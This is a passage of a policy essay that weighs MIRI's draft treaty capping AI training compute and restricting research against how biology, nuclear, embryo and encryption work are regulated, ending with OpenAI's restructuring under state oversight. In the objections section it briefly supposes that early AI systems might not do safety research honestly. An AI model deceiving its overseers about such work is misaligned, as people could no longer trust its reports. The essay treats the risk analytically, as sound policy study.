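| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

The draft calls 10^22 the "Monitored Threshold", but the rules above it amount to licensing. A lab would first have to disclose its code, data and estimated computation. American and Chinese inspectors would then both have to approve the run in writing at the training site. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. A French university, for example, would need the consent of two foreign governments for a run one ten-thousandth the size of California's threshold.

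States would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, and move it into a monitored facility. The register would list each cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and would be updated every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university lab, so many academic groups would be close to the limit. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely, but most small clusters would have to move.

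The limits on chips and training work together and, like the 2023 licensing proposals, depend on hardware being countable. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A lab with an unregistered cluster could secretly pass the 10^22 limit but would struggle to reach 10^24.

### Limits on research and publication

The agreement would also restrict four kinds of research, whatever computing they used:

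- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computation it needs
- ways to train models across scattered computers or to evade the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that officials review it. States could not help with prohibited research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or several other means. Much of that list is ordinary university work. An open lab that discovered a much more efficient way to train language models could break the law by posting a paper about it, even if the lab never trained a large model. No article forbids a lab from publishing the weights of a model it trained within the limits.

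Officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI labs. Each country would need an agency that could impose penalties.

These restrictions wouldn't apply to research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, if it didn't advance general abilities. The technical body could also authorise exceptions to the training limits for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe. The United States or China could veto any exception. An evaluation usually means testing a model, so a lab that wanted to train a large new model by a safer method would have to argue to the director that this work was safe.

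### Which university and nonprofit projects would have to stop

Models that already exist would remain available. The table uses the estimates given earlier to show what would happen if a lab started a training run of the same size after the agreement came into force.

| Run | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training a finished 50-billion-parameter model on 10 billion more tokens | 3 × 10^21 | Free |
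| EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Ai2's largest OLMo 2 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Apertus, larger version | 6.7 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

Ai2 could keep a model of the same size just under the limit by training it on 5 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion. The Swiss consortium would have to cut its training run by 85%. These projects are far too small for the American laws to apply. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit of 10^24 operations costs only around a million dollars, which a large research grant could cover.

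Under the proposed agreement, LawZero could train a 50-billion-parameter open model on up to 33 billion further tokens without approval, and on up to 333 billion with approval. Beyond that, the ban would apply. MIRI expects the list of approved methods to contain those that existed before the agreement, so if LawZero later invented a new way to train its Scientist AI, it could not use that method above 10^22 operations unless the technical body added it to the list. It could not build the frontier-scale version without an exception.

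Researchers who study the internals of published models would lose little, because that work mostly involves running models that already exist.

### Why the limits are so low

The strict threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, but MIRI doesn't think current models are dangerous in the relevant sense. It chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but measuring them after training might be too late. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the driver should brake because the distance is unknown.

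The limit also has to allow for better algorithms and data, which reduce the computation needed for the same result. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

operations needed = 10^26 ÷ r^t

| Yearly reduction | Needed after three years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 7.8 years |
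| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly reduction of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Newer estimates can be much higher. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress measures how much less computation later developers need to match what others have already done, so the figure doesn't mean that the leading models improve at that speed. But catch-up progress is what matters for a law meant to keep a known capability from spreading. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit one invention, the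 transformer design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction.

These estimates differ too much to show how long any fixed limit would last. If regulators lowered the strict threshold to keep pace with even the threefold rate, after three years it would be 3.7 × 10^22 operations, less than EleutherAI's volunteers used for a model they released in 2022. At the same rate, the limit on unregistered hardware would fall from 16 chips to less than one. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

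The proposals restrict research so that algorithms don't improve and the limits on training can stay where they are. Without restrictions on research, a cap on training would either weaken each year or have to be lowered repeatedly, covering ever smaller labs.

### MIRI's own research and its secrecy

MIRI began restricting its own publications in November 2018, seven years before it drafted the agreement, when it adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default research". Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes the rule that most results would "remain internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that open publication could speed progress towards a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction to such worries it had seen.

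The research MIRI withheld was small in scale but ambitious. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes a search for new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to the gradient-descent methods used in modern machine learning. The researchers wanted systems that people could understand and direct, and did not aim to beat existing methods on efficiency. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would allow the technical body to restrict research in approaches other than machine learning if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence, so it might have covered MIRI's own programme had that succeeded.

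Scher and colleagues do not exempt their own field from the limits they propose. They write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and hope that the limits can be narrow, though perhaps "somewhat broad within AI". Their willingness to bind people like themselves suggests that they are sincere. But MIRI had less to lose by 2025 than in 2018, because it had shifted from technical research towards policy, a change that a reader welcomed in a comment on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. Withholding results voluntarily is also much easier than obeying an inspector, since MIRI decided for itself what was too dangerous to share.

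### Objections and the authors' replies

The monitoring would be intrusive, especially for researchers whose jobs and conversations interested two foreign powers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse it, but they argue that the present course is worse because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since others would see the draft as accepting a definite loss of privacy to guard against a speculative danger.

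The restrictions on science are hard to confine because their boundaries are vague and can move. A lab might not know whether a new method would "significantly" increase a model's abilities until it tried the method. In an emergency, the technical body's director could immediately widen the restrictions for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep the changes. In the United States, a rule that stopped researchers from publishing would also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. University researchers would probably have the best case, since commercial research may receive weaker protection. Scher and colleagues point to older secrecy rules in nuclear science, but acknowledge that the courts never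 settled whether those rules were constitutional.

A halt could also prevent some safety research. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports slowing AI down, but disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to give up technical work and campaign almost entirely for restraint. It also warns that a particular restriction can do more harm than good even while serious risks remain. MIRI's draft would still allow a good deal of safety work, since researchers could test existing models and train them further within the limits. However, they could not test a safety method on a model more capable than any that exists. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think a more capable model might be impossible to contain. They also doubt that AI systems could solve the safety problem during a short pause, since early systems might be unable to do the work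 or might not do it honestly.

Some states might refuse to join, or join and cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their agreement would therefore deny chips to countries outside the coalition and let members impose sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

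These measures are more convincing against large projects than small ones. Intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but MIRI concedes that nobody could reliably monitor clusters of 16. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A few researchers with ordinary computers and a new idea might escape notice. The agreement would therefore be easiest to enforce against institutions like Ai2 and the Swiss universities, which announce what they train.

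Scher and colleagues also admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement. Most of the disagreement is about how likely extinction is, because few people would accept such limits to prevent a danger they considered remote.

### A single public laboratory

Another proposal, from a 2023 paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, would allow only one institution in the world, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it, share its benefits and forbid such work everywhere else. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) calls the plan "concrete and promising" and describes MAGIC as an international organisation that would oversee a moratorium on training above a certain amount of computation.

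MIRI's draft does not include such a laboratory at the start. Scher and colleagues argue that an international body would know no better than a company how to make superintelligence safe. They mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the halt, so the two plans differ partly over when a shared project should begin.

Under MAGIC, an independent nonprofit could build narrow systems, such as a weather-forecasting model, and train general-purpose models below the cap. It could also study published models and develop safety methods on small ones. Whether Ai2 or the Swiss consortium could continue at their present scale would depend on where MAGIC's members set the cap. Neither could ever compete with MAGIC, and a lab like LawZero could test its ideas at frontier scale only if MAGIC adopted them or hired the lab's researchers.

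MAGIC would keep its work under tight security, and outside scientists could check its safety claims only if its member states gave them access. Unlike the research centre that LAION requested in 2023, it would not be a shared computer for open groups.

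## How biology, nuclear science and encryption research are regulated

Governments have overseen noncommercial laboratories in other hazardous fields for decades, and the rules rarely depend on whether a laboratory earns a profit. A university or charity usually becomes subject to them because it accepts a government grant, keeps a dangerous material, operates a certain facility, performs a certain procedure, or produces certain information. People who propose rules for AI have borrowed all of these criteria, which would cover very different groups of labs.

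### Recombinant DNA and the conditions on grants

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what the altered microbes might do outside the laboratory. In 1974, a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the experiments it thought riskiest. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976.

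The NIH guidelines cover all recombinant DNA work at any institution that receives NIH money for such research, including privately funded projects. The institution must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution, to review experiments and check the precautions. More than a thousand of these committees are registered with NIH. If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding, or insist on approving every project in advance. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants and a senior post after he tried a genetic treatment on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without his university's approval.

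Companies without NIH money had no such duties. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed. Most companies followed the guidelines anyway, partly to make legislation look unnecessary. NIH helped by agreeing to review plans that companies submitted voluntarily and to protect their trade secrets. A company that ignored the accepted standard would also have had a weak defence if sued after an accident. A few places made compliance compulsory. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied the guidelines to all recombinant DNA work in the city, so Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the biotechnology firms that later settled there had to follow them.

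Tying rules to federal grants, as NIH did for gene splicing, would work badly for AI today. Most people who could splice genes in the 1970s worked at places that depended on NIH funding, and companies recruited from laboratories where the guidelines were already routine. The leading AI developers get their money from sales and investment. Such a rule would bind Ai2, which won a $75 million award from the National Science Foundation in 2025, but not Safe Superintelligence. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would suit later controversies, partly because so many scientists now worked for companies.

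### Gain-of-function research without federal money

President Trump tried to address this gap in biology with Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025. The order required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it also gave the White House science office 180 days to develop a strategy to govern, limit and track such research when it has no federal funding. That period ended on 1 November 2025.

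Officials acted quickly on the research they funded. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists implementing notices from 7 May and 18 June 2025, the second on ending or suspending projects. Agencies suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to a Chinese-language report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The projects were still suspended in September 2026.

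The full policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for work that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes that could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). These include making a pathogen more transmissible, making a vaccine less effective against it and recreating an extinct pathogen. Earlier policies relied more on lists of pathogens, while this one can apply to any microbe. Work that only might lead to one of the outcomes can still get a grant, but an independent body has to review it first, normally within 90 days.

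A university that receives federal life-science money must check all its life-science research against these definitions, whoever pays for it. If it finds privately funded gain-of-function work, it must report the work to its main federal funder every year. The policy strongly encourages the university to prevent such work but does not forbid it. A charity or company with no federal money has no duties under the policy, but the government encourages it to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so "may affect future eligibility" for grants and contracts.

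Enforcement also depends on federal funding, so it would not affect a laboratory funded entirely by a private donor. An institution can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years, and it may be held responsible for a researcher's violation. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work is harmless. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that a false declaration could expose an institution to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain public money by deception.

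According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country requires "additional statutory action". A working group of officials is to explore the options. More than fourteen months after the president asked for a strategy on research outside federal funding, the government still had none. Presidents can attach conditions to grants, but they generally need Congress to impose rules on a charity that takes no federal grants. Biden partly got around this limit for AI by using the Defense Production Act, but only to require reports.

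According to 虎嗅网, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the policy might be too loose or too strict in practice. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thought its purpose was to frighten people away from all infectious disease research. The suspended tuberculosis projects support part of her complaint, because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a further worry that the policy, which it said would take effect in mid-November, could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. AI laws that define their scope by what a model *could* do would create a similar problem for researchers.

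The policy excludes purely computational research, which remains fundable even if its purpose is to design new biological agents, unless it involves certain foreign countries or organisations. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent. A university group could therefore train a model on virus genomes and publish the weights without breaking the policy. Biden's order would have required reports on such a model if it exceeded a fairly low compute threshold. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the group has no power over research.

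### Listed pathogens

The American select agent programme applies to anyone who holds one of several dozen listed pathogens or toxins, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, however their work is funded. Congress first regulated transfers in 1996, after a man with no research purpose ordered plague bacteria by post. It extended the rules to possession in 2002, after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001.

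A university that wants to keep a select agent must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. It must secure the laboratory, keep an inventory and admit inspectors, and the government checks the background of everyone who will have access. About 230 organisations are registered. Possessing a select agent without registering is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The rules exempt listed toxins below a set weight, much as a compute threshold exempts small models.

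The CDC has used its powers against large universities. In 2007 it halted all select agent research at Texas A&M University, which had not reported a researcher's infection with *Brucella*, one of the listed bacteria. The university paid a $1 million fine the next year.

The US Federal Select Agent Program controls organisms and the genetic material that can produce them, but not descriptions of them, such as genome sequences. In 2005, scientists published the complete genome of the 1918 influenza virus, and a CDC team rebuilt the virus. Within weeks, the government added the rebuilt virus to the programme's list of controlled agents, but the sequence remained public.

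Model weights don't fit this division well. They are information, like a genome sequence, but a user needs no laboratory to turn them into a working system. They are also easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, the larger Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in about 19 minutes over a gigabit connection. A register of holders could work for a closed model kept on a few guarded servers, whether a charity or a company holds it. For open weights, officials would have to register everyone who had downloaded them.

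### Licences for reactors and embryo research

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids any person to operate a reactor without a licence, except at some government facilities. It defines "person" to include any "public or private institution", so a state university cannot argue that the Act doesn't cover it, as it might under California's AI law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses about 30 research and test reactors, most of them at universities. Reed College, a small liberal arts college in Oregon, has run one since 1968. Its operators are mainly undergraduates, who must each pass an NRC examination before operating the controls.

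A reactor licensee must analyse possible accidents, guard its fuel, admit inspectors and show that it can pay to dismantle the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine the licensee or shut down the reactor. In February 2021, fuel overheated in a research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory in Maryland, and the NRC did not let the reactor restart until March 2023.

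The law does make things easier for research, however. It requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation needed for safety and security, and to permit "widespread and diverse research and development". Universities pay no licence fees, and the government covers most of their liability for an accident. A reactor can keep its research licence even if it sells some services, as long as no more than 75% of its annual cost goes to producing things for sale. American AI laws have no similar provisions. They base a lab's duties on size and revenue and, apart from New York's university exemption, take no account of its purpose. A research licence for large training runs, with the same safety checks but lower fees and public insurance, would address the complaint about small budgets without exempting anyone.

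British law licenses the procedure itself in embryo research. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without permission from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Each research project needs its own licence, which lasts at most three years. The researchers must show that their work serves a purpose listed in the Act and requires human embryos, and an ethics committee must approve it. Working without a licence can lead to up to two years in prison, and keeping an embryo longer than 14 days, which no licence can allow, can lead to up to ten.

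Most people who need these licences work at universities, clinics and charities, and only a few dozen projects have one at any time. In September 2015, Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute, a London charity, applied to edit the genes of embryos, and the authority approved her application on 1 February 2016. A laboratory with stable funding can tolerate a wait of less than five months, but an AI group that had reserved time on a supercomputer might lose its reservation.

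In the United States, federal restrictions on embryo research depend on who funds it. Since 1996, Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, but no federal law forbids a private clinic or charity to do it. Some American laboratories have therefore separated their privately funded embryo work from their federally funded work. In Britain, the law on embryo research also applies to privately funded work.

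The 14-day limit also resembles a compute threshold. The committee that proposed it in 1984, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, wanted a line that inspectors could check, and chose roughly when the first trace of a body axis appears. For decades the limit restricted nobody, because embryos did not survive that long in a dish. Then in 2016 two teams kept them alive for about 13 days, and scientists began asking for a later limit. Nonprofits are in a similar position with the 10^26 threshold, because supporting it does not restrict their own work until they are able to reach it.

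Researchers can also now grow stem cells into structures that resemble embryos but probably fall outside the Act's definition of an embryo. British scientists drew up a voluntary code for these structures in 2024. If a law licensed particular AI training methods, researchers would develop methods outside its scope even sooner, because AI methods change faster than those in embryo research.

### Secret knowledge and published knowledge

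Some rules apply to what researchers know. Ordinary American classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act goes further, treating information about making nuclear weapons or enriching uranium as secret from the moment someone creates it, unless officials have declassified it. A professor who discovered a better enrichment method could go to prison for sharing it, regardless of who funded the work.

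SILEX, the laser enrichment process that Altman mentioned in 2015, is the only known case in which officials have used this power on privately developed technology. An Australian company, Silex Systems, invented the process. In 2001 the US Department of Energy ruled that parts of it were secret. Development continued, and in 2012 the NRC licensed a plant in North Carolina that was to use it. A business could operate under this secrecy because it could sell the product without publishing the method, but an open lab would have had to abandon its policy of publishing.

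A separate law lets officials order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and more than 5,000 such orders are in force. In 1978, George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a device for encrypting messages. He and his university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months.

These rules don't affect most university research, but export controls could cover much of it. The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries. Showing controlled technology to a foreign student in an American laboratory also counts as an export. Without exclusions, much ordinary teaching would require a licence, so the regulations exclude published information and fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. A laboratory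 loses the exclusion for fundamental research if it accepts restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons.

These exclusions apply to open research regardless of a lab's legal form. Ai2 could rely on them for most of its work, but Safe Superintelligence, which keeps its research secret, could not. The EU's AI Act instead exempts research according to its purpose, so a lab can qualify without publishing anything. In American controls on military technology, the fundamental research exclusion covers only accredited universities, not independent institutes. New York's AI law also limits its exemption to accredited universities.

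Universities and their researchers can be penalised for work that the exclusions don't cover. John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009 for giving Chinese and Iranian students access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. The exclusions never cover physical items. Princeton University paid $54,000 in 2021 to settle 37 alleged violations after its researchers sent animal pathogens to laboratories abroad without licences.

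### Bernstein and the publication of code

The exclusion for published information did not always extend to encryption software. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and officials treated posting its code online as an export. Violators faced up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but refused permission for a floppy disk with the same code.

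Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it while he was a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley. Officials told him in the early 1990s that he needed a licence to publish the program, so he sued. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was unconstitutional, because officials could refuse or delay a licence with no firm time limit and the applicant had no right to go to court.

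The ruling carries less legal weight than its fame suggests, because the appeals court withdrew it later that year to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules, letting people post encryption source code freely once they had notified officials by email, and the rehearing never took place. A different appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. In 2001, however, a court in New York upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but allowed the order because it was aimed at what the program did.

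An AI lab's papers and training code closely resemble Bernstein's work, so requiring a licence to publish them would be hard to defend. The case for protecting a model's weights is weaker, because nobody can read them as an argument or an explanation. The Bernstein panel stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and it expressly left open whether machine code, which only computers use, has the same protection.

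The law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Open labs can reasonably reply that scientists publish weights so that others can examine them. Even if courts accepted that reply, the 2001 decision suggests that they might allow a narrow rule directed at what a model can do. A licensing system with deadlines and a right of appeal would have a better chance in court than the one Bernstein challenged. No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects distributing weights, so neither a regulator nor an open lab can count on winning.

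### The January 2025 export rule on model weights

The Commerce Department avoided this question when it first put model weights under export control. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS describes the control in the official abstract as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

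The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the rule exempted all open-weight models, even those above that threshold. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This second exemption made sense because a foreign government has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. It also meant that controls on a closed model would end once an open model surpassed it. If the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Mozilla reported, controls on a leading closed model would have ended roughly four months after its release.

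The rule was stricter about ordinary research exchanges. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) allowed exports of controlled weights to "entities" headquartered in a group of allied countries, provided that they stored the weights securely. The same terms applied to charities and companies. LawZero could have received a closed frontier model from an American lab because Canada was in the group, but the universities behind Apertus would have needed a licence because Switzerland was not in it.

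The rule could also apply to models that foreigners trained themselves. If the Swiss consortium had used American-controlled chips to train a closed model above the threshold, the weights of that model and any further-trained version would have fallen under American export law. The consortium could have avoided this by publishing the weights. A lab would thus have needed permission to share a dangerous model with one trusted partner in Switzerland, but not to release it to the whole world.

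That result is hard to justify on grounds of risk, but there were practical reasons for it. The regulations had long excluded published information, and a ban on publication would have risked another lawsuit like Bernstein. In 2024 another Commerce agency, the NTIA, had advised the government to monitor open models but keep the option to restrict future classes of weights if the risks sufficiently outweighed the benefits. The export rule followed the first half of this advice.

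The control on weights never took practical effect. Exporters were to begin complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, held that this announcement was also a rule, so Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the department was "operating as though the rule has been rescinded" although the original rule was still law. A new rule formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

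The replacement rule concentrates on computers. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides organisations based in China and some other countries with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips can deliver. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, that many chips could train Ai2's largest OLMo 2 model in about six and a half weeks, so the threshold is low enough to affect academic projects. A public supercomputing centre in Europe that gave a Chinese university that much computing power might need a licence even if it charged nothing.

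The department may not be able to enforce all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had told companies that providing computing capacity was not an export. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it this power, which Congress hasn't passed. An agency that extends an old statute to cover AI risks having a court reject its interpretation.

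The US government has continued to leave open-weight models out of AI oversight. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the administration finalised a voluntary review of AI models in August 2026 without publishing it, and that according to leaked details the review doesn't cover open-weight models.

### How far the comparisons hold for AI

The table shows whom these older rules would cover if legislators copied them for AI.

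| Rule | AI version | Ai2 | Safe Superintelligence | Someone using downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Labs with federal AI grants follow safety rules in all their work | Covered | Not covered without a grant | Not covered |
| Select agents | Holders of listed weights register | Covered if its models are listed | Covered if its models are listed | Covered, but hard to find |
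| Reactor licence | Operators of very large clusters need a licence | Not covered at its present scale | Covered if it runs such a cluster | Not covered |
| Embryo licence | Certain training runs need approval | Covered for those runs | Covered for those runs | Covered only for further training |
| Atomic secrecy | Certain methods are secret from the start | Could not publish them | Could use them under guard | Could not pass them on |

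Reactors are the closest comparison. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI hardware is unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies make the best chips. They compare it with the uranium needed for nuclear programmes. The size of the machines supports their argument. The 45-megawatt cluster described earlier would draw more than four times as much power as the largest American university reactor gives off in heat, so a physics department could not hide it.

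Unlike a reactor, a data centre can be used for almost anything, so an inspector who counts the chips learns little about whether they are training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. British embryo licences avoid this problem by covering the project as well as the building, and MIRI's draft agreement would similarly require approval for training runs. Closing a data centre also leaves any models its owner has already published available, whereas closing a reactor stops the reaction.

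Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the nuclear approach more generally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limits on who can have powerful AI would be very hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall, would concentrate the technology in a few hands, and would leave society badly prepared when the controls failed. They would instead build resilience, for example by repairing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Jeremy Howard objected to licences on similar grounds in 2023.

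This is a strong argument against trying to control weights that are already public. It is less convincing against licences for the largest training runs, because a regulator only needs to delay dangerous abilities long enough for defences to improve. Select agent rules don't prevent every theft either. The disagreement depends heavily on how much time defenders would need. They can repair some software flaws in days, but a vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and a four-month gap between closed and open models gives them little time to do that.

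## The record of mission-driven labs on accepting oversight

University biologists mostly followed the NIH guidelines, but they could have lost grants if they hadn't. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have made some of the best-known promises about oversight in AI, depend on investors and customers rather than grants. Much of their record consists of statements, and a lab can endorse a rule without giving anything up. Binding rules are better evidence that a lab accepts oversight, and the best evidence is a lab obeying one when that requires a real sacrifice.

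### OpenAI's changes of legal form

OpenAI operated purely as a nonprofit for a little over three years. It said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and in March 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control to take investment. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond the caps. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

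A year earlier, OpenAI had published a charter promising to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI would settle the details case by case. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, as Sutskever had privately proposed in 2016.

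In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI complained in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then OpenAI had already announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

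OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The new structure removed the caps on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. At a later valuation of $852 billion, a stake of that size would be worth about $220 billion. In exchange for this fixed share, the nonprofit gave up its claim on all returns above the caps. The share is worth more than the old claim if profits are modest, but much less if they are enormous.

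### Oversight through charity law

The two attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI's parent was a charity. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, so the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes its beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

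An ordinary company can change its purpose if its directors and shareholders agree. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that no charity controls, and under Delaware law only its shareholders, generally those who together own at least 2% of the stock, can sue to enforce its duty to balance profit against the public benefit. OpenAI had to satisfy two public officials before it could restructure, and Delaware's review took more than a year. The delay gave the officials leverage because OpenAI's investors were waiting for the new structure.

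OpenAI accepted many conditions. The table shows the most important ones in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware also obtained most of these.

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | This lasts only while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The directors judge what the mission requires |
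| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit it | Only the committee's chair has to stay off the company's board |
| The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or of mission | The agreement gives the state no veto |
| Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter | The office gets information but no right to test models |

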